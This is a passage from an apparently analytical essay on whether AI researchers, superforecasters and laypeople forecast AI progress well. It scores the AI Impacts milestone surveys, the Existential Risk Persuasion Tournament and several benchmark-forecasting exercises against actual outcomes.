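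The COVID-19 pandemic is a better example of abrupt change. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 laypeople for *How Well Did Experts and Laypeople Forecast the Size of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (2021). Each person made four predictions about the end of the year, including the number of deaths in the UK, and for each gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure.

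If the experts had been well calibrated, three of their four ranges would have contained the answer on average. Only 1.8 did, and the experts greatly underestimated the pandemic. The laypeople did even worse, including those in the top quarter on a numeracy test. Without that comparison, someone could use the result as an example of experts failing to see a break coming.

Experienced forecasters did better than laypeople. According to Leech and Yagudin, users of the forecasting site Metaculus beat a panel of experts at predicting American cases and deaths. In a larger project, the forecasting company Hypermind asked experts and experienced forecasters 217 questions about infectious diseases. The forecasters were about 3% more accurate than the average expert, and people who were both did best. However, the experts had all volunteered, so they may have been better at forecasting than most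 of their colleagues.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now also act as generalist forecasters. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters on questions about economic data, conflicts, share prices and current events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events.

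The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical estimate of how well superforecasters would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. The result also can't settle whether breadth or depth makes a good forecaster, because these systems can draw on specialist writing about almost every subject.

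### When subject knowledge helps

Whether specialists have an advantage depends partly on the question. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. Specialists had postgraduate training in a relevant subject and saw the topic as central to their work. They beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders. Even 25 years ahead, they could tell which countries would build nuclear weapons, a result that *Exploring the Limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, calls a surprise.

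One plausible reason is that a nuclear weapons programme takes years and needs particular materials and equipment, which specialists know how to look for, whereas a border can change because one government suddenly collapses. If so, AI specialists should be better at predicting developments that depend on slow, visible inputs, such as computing power, than at predicting when someone will have a new idea.

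The evidence for the specialists' advantage is thin. The samples were small, the forecasters had little time, and the results depended on a few events. The advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

Private information can also help forecasters. In December 2021, American intelligence agencies were already warning that Russia might invade Ukraine. Metaculus users didn't put the chance above 50% until mid-February, days before the invasion. In the 2005 study, though, experts with access to classified information were no more accurate than others.

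Feedback helps people turn knowledge into good probabilities. Gardner and Tetlock note that weather forecasters and professional bridge players are among the best-calibrated groups psychologists have studied. Weather forecasters make explicit predictions and soon find out whether they were right. Political experts who make vague predictions about the next decade get no comparable feedback, however much they know.

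Forecasters also need to know how probabilities combine over time. If a field has a 5% chance of a paradigm shift each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one shift within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Adding the yearly chances would wrongly give 50%, and averaging them would wrongly give 5%. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues point out that people often underestimate how quickly such risks accumulate. A researcher could estimate the yearly chance correctly and still get the ten-year forecast badly wrong.

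In the Hypermind project, the most accurate people had both subject knowledge and forecasting practice. Leech and Yagudin suspected that knowledge might matter even more in machine learning, where a forecaster has to understand technical results to predict the next ones. They suggested recruiting machine learning researchers who enjoy forecasting, instead of relying on generalists, but were only 40% confident that this would work better.

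## How AI researchers' survey forecasts compare with events

Since 2016, several thousand AI researchers have predicted when AI would reach specific milestones, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to check some of the forecasts. Most of these forecasts come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016, they emailed 1,634 people who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 answered.

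The group repeated the survey in summer 2022 with authors from the same two conferences, and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports 738 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a third round in October 2023, which added authors from four more venues, offered each participant $50, and received responses from 2,778 people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analyses a similar survey that a partly separate team ran in 2019. That team also asked some of the 2016 respondents the same questions again.

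All three AI Impacts surveys included the same 32 narrow milestones, with small changes of wording. They range from folding laundry to proving new theorems, and each respondent saw only a few, chosen at random. A milestone counts as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it tried. The surveys also covered high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the full automation of labour, when machines could do the same for every occupation.

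| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 (looser definition) | 296 | 20% | 2060 | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey data in December 2024 and a guide to its methods in October 2025, but its blog listed no newer survey at the start of 2026.

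### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the 2016 milestone forecasts in February 2023. Levermore used the answers of respondents who had named the years by which each milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The scoring allowed a year for the definition of "feasible", so it covered the first five and a half years of the forecasts. By Levermore's count, ten of the 32 milestones had happened, compared with about nine implied by the forecasts.

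The panel's Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better), while answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Levermore then shifted all the forecast dates to test whether the panel had been too cautious or too bold. The score rose to 0.26 or 0.27 (Levermore gives both figures) with every milestone 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.29 with every milestone 1.5 times closer, so the researchers had judged the overall pace of progress well.

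The panel was less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Levermore tested this by shuffling the forecasts among the milestones once, which gave a score of 0.31. That shuffle was unlucky. With each forecast rounded to 10%, 50% or 90%, as in Levermore's test, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. A forecaster who gave every milestone a 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the panel. Levermore thought the rounding was somewhat unfair to the panel, so its real advantage over this simple forecast may be a little larger.

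AI had progressed faster than the panel expected with language and code, and more slowly with games and robots. It had not reached four of the seven milestones in the 50% group: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and laundry. It had reached six of the 24 in the 10% group, including writing simple Python programs, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions.

The date of the survey may help explain this. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol two months earlier, and learning to play games was one of the most celebrated uses of deep learning. The transformer was introduced a year later. Researchers who extrapolated from the successes of 2016 would have expected too much progress in games and too little in language, which is the kind of mistake we would expect if expertise made them worse at anticipating paradigm shifts. But the respondents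 still expected about the right number of milestones overall.

### Milestones that had already happened

In his 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander compared the first two AI Impacts surveys with events. He was impressed by the 2016 panel. Of the milestones whose dates he could check, the panel predicted six too early and six too late, and only the Angry Birds milestone fell outside its 90% range. The panel's median date for AI writing a good high-school history essay was 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right.

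The 2022 panel did far worse. Its median dates were too late for all nine milestones that had already happened or were about to, and it had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. The panel expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although the AI system Pluribus had beaten elite poker players in 2019. It also expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2025, which AI had learned to do in 2021.

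Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and so interpreted the questions as requiring something harder. Alexander checked this using milestones that AI had not yet reached when the survey closed in August 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, and his judges ruled that it met five of them. Respondents' median forecasts for those five had ranged from four to ten years. The correlation between the order in which respondents expected milestones to be reached and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

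Something similar had happened in 2019, when Zhang and colleagues' respondents gave an even chance that AI would beat professional testers at all Atari games by 2024. In March 2020, about six months after the survey, DeepMind announced a system that beat the standard human benchmark on those games. Zhang and colleagues count the milestone as met, though Alexander does not.

These mistakes show that many AI researchers knew little about recent work outside their own specialties. Because AI Impacts assigned milestones at random, most people who answered the poker question had probably never worked on poker. The errors are therefore little evidence about whether specialists misjudge their own subject, but they suggest that these forecasts needed more specific expertise than a general background in AI research.

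### Naming the same distance each time

Alexander suggested why similar groups of researchers could look so accurate in one survey and so inaccurate in the next. The writer Charles Platt had observed that people always seem to expect human-level AI in about 30 years. Respondents might answer milestone questions in the same way, by choosing a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible task. Someone who always says "six years" would have said 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If the milestone then arrived in 2023, the first answer would look good and the second bad, although the same method produced both.

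We can test the hypothesis by comparing the 2016 and 2022 surveys. If forecasters always place a milestone the same number of years away, its forecast date should move by six years between the surveys, but if they have a fixed date in mind, it shouldn't move unless they learn something new. The forecast date for the median milestone moved by three years, halfway between the two.

The answers also bunched on round numbers, which suggests they were rough guesses. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports a median forecast of exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones. In Alexander's table for 2022, the median was exactly five years for 16 milestones and exactly ten for six. The panel now expected many milestones sooner, but it gave the same five years to folding laundry, assembling Lego sets, matching the best students in a mathematics contest, and winning at poker,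 which AI could already do.

A forecast date that keeps moving later isn't always a mistake. If a milestone has a steady 6.7% chance of being reached each year, its median date stays ten years away until it is reached, because the chance of going ten years without reaching it is (1 − 0.067)¹⁰, or about 0.5. The Angry Birds forecast had to move later because its original date had passed. A constant distance can be justified while a milestone is still open, but poker no longer was in 2022.

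Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence also fit the hypothesis badly. If respondents had kept placing it 45 years away, the forecast date would have moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2067 in the 2022 survey, but it barely changed. It then moved 13 years earlier in the about 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Respondents changed their forecasts in response to a large advance, but mostly after seeing it.

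### Two mathematics milestones

Alexander wrote too early to see the 2016 panel's two largest errors, which were both in forecasts about mathematics. The panel's median date for AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students in North America, was 2051. Its median date for AI to routinely think up and prove, without help, theorems that top mathematics journals would publish was 2066. In 2022 the median dates were 2027 for the contest and 2037 for the theorems.

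AI met the Putnam milestone in late 2025. In November, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the top human score was 90. Those problems had been public for almost a year, but a system from the start-up Axiom solved all twelve of the new problems in the December 2025 contest, some of them after the time limit.

The theorem milestone is harder to date, but 2026 is a reasonable choice. Many of the proofs that AI systems had produced by that autumn would clearly merit publication in a top journal. A strict judge might pick a later year because a system must also routinely choose its own theorems. Each later year would reduce the 2016 panel's 40-year error by only one year.

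| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | When AI met it | Error in 2016 | Error in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 | 40 years too late | 11 years too late |
| Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 | 26 years too late | 2 years too late |
| High-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | None | 2 years too late |
| World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 | None | 8 years too late |
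| Folding laundry | 2021 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 | At least 2 years too early | Unknown |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by mid-2023 | At least 3 years too early | Unknown |

Measured in years, the errors for mathematics are much larger than those for laundry and games, partly because the panel expected mathematics to take so much longer. A four-year forecast can overestimate the wait by at most four years, so ratios give a fairer comparison. The panel overestimated the wait for the Putnam milestone by a factor of almost four, forecasting 35 years when it took a little over nine. For theorems, the factor was about five. The panel underestimated the wait for Angry Birds by a factor of at least 1.75, forecasting four years when it took at least seven.

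The 2016 panel considered such rapid progress possible. Its median respondent gave a 10% chance of publishable theorems by 2026 and a 10% chance of Putnam success by 2031. Some events given a 10% chance will happen even when a panel is well calibrated, so two surprises among 32 milestones are not strong evidence of poor calibration. The two probably count as little more than one, since reasoning models were behind much of the progress on both. But they weaken Levermore's favourable verdict, because AI had met neither milestone when Levermore scored the forecasts in early 2023, and the panel got credit for thinking both unlikely.

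Researchers realized that their forecasts about mathematics had been too cautious well before reasoning models arrived. By 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3, the forecast for the Putnam contest had moved 29 years earlier and the one for theorems 12 years earlier, according to Zhang and colleagues. The accuracy of the 2022 Putnam forecast may be partly luck, since 15 other milestones got the same date. But a shift of that size in three years is hard to explain by a habit of naming round numbers, and it is evidence against the idea that insiders are always the last to notice.

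The respondents still expected research mathematics to take AI much longer than contest mathematics. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added a question about solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The respondents expected this to take 27 years, longer than any of the other 38 tasks. OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, less than three years after the survey.

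### How the wording changes the answer

The surveys used two types of question about dates. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The others gave the probability that it would happen within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. A consistent forecaster would express the same beliefs either way, but people who were asked for probabilities tended to expect slower progress. In 2016, the group asked for years gave a 50% chance of an AI-written top-40 song within ten years, while the group asked for probabilities gave 27.5%.

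Levermore checked ten milestones and found that asking for probabilities instead of years produced later forecasts for five, earlier ones for two and no difference for three. The difference can be large. In 2023, respondents who named years expected high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, while those who gave probabilities expected it in 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate, so they average the two. Levermore calculated the score of 0.21 using only the respondents who named years, and the score for the others could be quite different.

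A second change of wording had an even larger effect. In 2016 the forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 2061, but the forecast for every occupation was 2138, which is 77 years later. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Among people asked for probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

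The two questions differed in ways that may explain the gap between the forecasts, which was still about 70 years in 2023. Before answering the occupations question, respondents who got it had to say when AI would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be replaced. Picturing particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles, such as physical work, that they overlooked when thinking about "tasks" in general. Only respondents who got the tasks question were told to assume that no disaster would interrupt science. Grace and colleagues suggest both explanations, but they don't know what caused the gap.

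Definitions can also make one survey look more cautious than another. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Their definition required a machine only to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts required it to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey gave later dates than those in earlier surveys, but because the definitions differed, this doesn't show that researchers had become more sceptical.

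Because of these effects, a writer can easily support the claim that experts underestimate AI by quoting 2138, or the opposite claim by quoting 2061. Only 8% of respondents in 2016 said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive, so most probably had no settled view.

### Whether deeper experts answered differently

The surveys found no clear sign that senior researchers gave later dates than junior ones, as they should have if deep expertise made researchers slow to expect change. In 2016, neither years since starting a PhD nor number of citations predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence. Zhang and colleagues got the same result in 2019 with citations and years since an undergraduate degree. In 2023, time in the field and citations again had no significant effect on the 1,714 answers to the question.

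The 2016 survey was too small to rule out a moderate effect of seniority. Grace and colleagues' regression estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Respondents one standard deviation more senior than average expected to wait about 10% longer, but the margin of error runs from 15% less to 42% more. In that survey, more senior people gave slightly later dates and more cited people gave slightly earlier ones. Both differences reversed in 2019, as one would expect if they were due to chance.

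In 2016, forecasts depended far more on where respondents had studied. Those with undergraduate degrees from North America expected to wait 74 years, compared with 30 for those with degrees from Asia. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap, but it is unlikely to reflect depth of expertise, since the regression controlled for seniority and citations.

The surveys are a limited test of the claim, partly because few respondents had the long careers it concerns. The median career in 2016 was six years, and in 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area for five. The most established researchers were also less likely to answer. In 2016, nonrespondents had been in the field for 11.1 years on average, compared with 8.6 for respondents, and had considerably more citations. In 2023, people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and people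 working in industry were 61% as likely. The surveys therefore missed many of the researchers with the most experience and the best access to leading systems.

The surveys also measured how long people had worked in AI but didn't measure how narrowly they had specialized. Most importantly, the analyses compare the dates people gave without assessing their accuracy. High-level machine intelligence has no agreed arrival date, so nobody can say whether senior or junior respondents were closer. Milestone forecasts could show which group was more accurate, since many milestones now have outcomes. No published analysis has compared the milestone forecasts of senior and junior researchers, although Zhang and colleagues planned to score individual respondents as more milestones were met. Each person forecast only a few milestones, so the comparison would need a large sample, but the 2023 survey may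 be large enough.

How much researchers have thought about the question might matter more than their experience. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median 9% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. But people may have thought about the subject more because they were already worried, and Grace and colleagues don't report whether the amount of thought was related to the dates respondents expected.

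Zhang and colleagues compared the forecasts of 49 people who were surveyed in both 2016 and 2019. These respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence for 2062 in the first survey and 2076 in the second. The group is small and the change was not statistically significant. It fits the idea that people push dates back as time passes, but these respondents may also have had reasons to become more sceptical.

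### Older comparisons with non-experts

Before these surveys, the best-known comparison of experts with non-experts came from Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. They collected 95 predictions made since 1950 of when human-level AI would arrive, and reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, an early sign of the constant distance that Alexander described.

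Katja Grace later found that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, which Sotala acknowledged in 2016. When AI Impacts reanalysed the predictions, the groups did differ. People working specifically on general AI expected it soonest, and other AI researchers expected it later. Most people outside the field expected it later still, but futurists expected it about as soon as the researchers working on general AI.

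That order is the reverse of what the common claim suggests, but it may come from how the sample was selected. People who publish predictions are not typical of their groups, and someone who expects human-level AI soon has more reason to work on it. The order changed when the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked both groups the same question in a 2017 survey. AI experts gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, and robotics experts by 2065. The non-experts, who said 2039, were readers of an online article about AI, so they were not typical of the public either.

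## AI experts and generalist forecasters on the same questions

AI experts and superforecasters both took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers wanted to compare superforecasters with people who had studied a particular danger to humanity. Both groups answered the same questions, and the institute combined each group's answers in the same way. This avoids the main flaw in the claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%.

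The contest had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Analysts sorted the experts by publications and work history into 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. The experts ranged from well-published AI researchers at leading laboratories to people who studied existential risk at think tanks. The institute didn't report how many of the 32 AI experts were machine learning researchers, so "AI expert" here doesn't always mean someone who builds AI.

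About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement worry about AI. If these experts expected faster progress than other people did, they may have entered the field because of that expectation rather than learned it there.

Participants first made forecasts alone and then worked in teams, where they wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The organisers offered money for accuracy and persuasiveness. For questions that nobody could check for decades, they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Many participants lost interest anyway. According to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. Some participants complained of careless answers, such as giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030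 than by 2050. Either group might have done better with more effort.

### Four results in AI

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* identifies four AI results that surprised both groups. Three were the best language model scores on the standard tests MATH (math contest problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was the gold-medal score that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

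| Result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

These figures are best read as the chance each group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. A well-calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many questions, because results would beat the forecaster's median as often as they fell short of it. Both groups were well below 50%, and the superforecasters were much further below it than the AI experts.

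On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% had a Brier score of (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% had a score of (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95. Their logarithmic scores were −ln(0.086), or 2.45, and −ln(0.023), or 3.77. Lower is better on both measures. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but both groups did much worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25 and 0.69.

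If AI had not won gold by 2025, the superforecasters would have scored better, but only by 0.007 on the Brier score and 0.07 on the logarithmic score. If both groups made these same forecasts on many similar questions, the superforecasters would score better overall only if fewer than about one in twenty of the breakthroughs happened. That threshold is nearly the same under both scoring rules.

The four results are related, so together they are weaker evidence than they look. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios in the table, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But MATH and the Olympiad both test contest mathematics, and general improvements in language models raised the scores on all three standard tests. Anyone who expected those models to improve quickly would have done better on all four questions than anyone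 who doubted it. If a single surprise explains all four results, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1. A reader who began with no opinion about which group understood AI better should then be about 75% confident that the experts did.

### All 38 questions

Across all the questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

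The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology, apparently because they expected more change in both fields. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

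That counts against the idea that experts are the last to expect change. It also weakens the case for crediting the AI experts with foresight, since a general tendency to expect progress in one's own field would produce both results. The comparison is rough, though, because the tournament had only nine climate experts.

The typical participant in either group didn't beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the recent trend. The institute notes that the formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians didn't beat trend extrapolation. Extrapolation is less useful for questions like the Olympiad one, which had few earlier results to extend.

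More answers are due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would again count heavily in the experts' favour, but a no would only slightly favour the superforecasters.

### Steinhardt's comparison on two benchmarks

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley whose group created the MATH test, began collecting forecasts before the tournament. In August 2021 his group commissioned professional forecasters on the site Hypermind to predict what the best scores on four benchmarks would be in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000.

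At the time, the best model scored 6.9% on MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the actual score was about 68%. Both results were far outside the range they had thought likely. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on a test of understanding video, but slower on one that used images altered to fool the model. The MATH forecast looked especially bad because the record score came out on the day the question closed.

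Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecasters expected too much when they predicted that models would pass 50% on MATH by 2025. At least one person had told the group that the test was pointless because it was far too hard for models. But few researchers had written down their predictions, so Steinhardt's suspicion was based on impressions from conversations.

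The next round changed Steinhardt's mind. In July 2022, Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023 as probability distributions, with the reasoning behind them. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was a surprise. Metaculus users did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range, even though they had an extra month of information.

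The tournament had asked for scores in 2024 and 2030, which weren't available yet. Steinhardt therefore judged its participants against Metaculus users' August 2023 predictions for 2024, which drew on almost a year's more evidence. Each group had named a score that it thought models had only a 5% chance of exceeding.

| Test | Chance of exceeding the AI experts' limit, according to Metaculus | Chance of exceeding the superforecasters' limit |
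|---|---|---|
| MATH | 15% | 25% |
| MMLU | 30% | 50% |

Both groups had been too confident in their upper limits, the superforecasters more so. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and his own forecasts about equal first, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally the Hypermind forecasters. He was ranking himself among others, used only two benchmarks, and scored part of the ranking against another forecast instead of actual results. But the actual results, when they came in, also placed the AI experts ahead of the superforecasters.

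Some of the superforecasters' difficulty came from not knowing about recent results. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Around the same time, Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50%. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in later stages, after they had heard about Minerva. In a field that moves this quickly, specialists are more likely to know the current record and so to start from the right place, though knowing it isn't foresight.

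Practice at forecasting also mattered. Steinhardt and the AI experts had almost the same median forecast for MATH in 2024, 80.7% and 80%, but Steinhardt set an upper limit of 97.5% and the experts set theirs at 95%. Metaculus users gave models a 7% chance of beating Steinhardt's limit, close to the intended 5%. Steinhardt credited this to having practised calibration, and came to think that researchers' formal forecasts deserve more trust than their informal remarks. The Hypermind project on infectious diseases also suggested that forecasting practice matters.

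Metaculus forecasts can't tell us whether experts or generalists forecast better, because anyone can forecast there, including AI researchers. They do show that a crowd doesn't always underestimate AI progress. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy analysed the site's tournament questions on AI, looking at where the true answers fell within the range of each forecast. The answers would have clustered towards one end if the users had been biased, but there was no clear sign of such clustering.

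### The AI Digest survey

At the end of 2024, 421 readers of the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, accepted its invitation to forecast the following year. Epoch AI reports that 73% of them said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and that four-fifths of that group had five years or less. The respondents expected much faster progress than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did, and half thought high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030.

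| Question | Value when the survey was open | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
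| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The last column refers to optional ranges that respondents gave, each meant to have an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 77% of the ranges across all seven questions did, which is very good calibration for a fast-moving field. The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Respondents expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and too little on Cybench and OSWorld, so their accuracy wasn't simply due to general optimism in a year of fast progress.

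Their largest error was on the companies' combined revenue, which was almost twice what the median respondent expected. This was partly because the starting figure they were given used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies' combined rate was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple, but even tripling the newer figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew by a factor of 4.8, so the growth rates they assumed would have produced a forecast that was much too low even from the newer figure.

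OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 25%. Before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was around 30% below the eventual result. Afterwards it was around 10% too high. The forecasters adjusted quickly and overshot only slightly, and part of the overshoot may have come from how the companies measured the score. OpenAI reported the 25% itself, but the forecasts were judged against Epoch AI's measurements, the highest of which for o3 was 18.7%. The low forecasts before the announcement show that these well-informed people did not expect so large a jump a few weeks before it happened.

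The respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high". OpenAI did raise it. One event doesn't prove that a 30% forecast was mistaken, but many respondents had said they didn't expect models to give non-experts much help. Epoch AI compares this with a study in which superforecasters and biology experts both greatly underestimated how much AI would help people with biological work. The biologists knew the subject well, but they had to predict how quickly AI would improve at it.

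Respondents gave their years of experience, so the survey data could be used to test whether depth of expertise affects accuracy. Epoch AI instead divided respondents by when they expected high-level machine intelligence. Those who expected it after 2030 scored slightly better on the five benchmarks than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could be chance. About 60 respondents had more than five years' experience in AI, which is enough to detect a large gap between them and less experienced respondents but probably not a small one. The survey also had no separate group of superforecasters, so it can't show how generalists would have done.

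### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks the same people for forecasts about AI every month. It began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy.

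The computer scientists predicted no less progress than the economists, which is evidence against the idea that deep knowledge of AI makes people slow to expect change. The institute compared each pair of expert groups on every question about the pace of progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20. People from industry didn't stand out either, although only 20 of them worked at one of five leading companies, too few to show much about whether inside access helps. Where experts and superforecasters disagreed in these early rounds, the experts usually expected more progress.

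Experts still underestimated progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert thought the best model would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, already matching the forecast for 2030. But the test had only 15 problems, so each one changed the score by almost seven points, which made it hard for anyone to forecast. GPT-5.2 had solved five problems, while earlier models had solved three between them and no more than one each.

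In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel to forecast a smoother measure, the time horizon estimated by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The panel predicted the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

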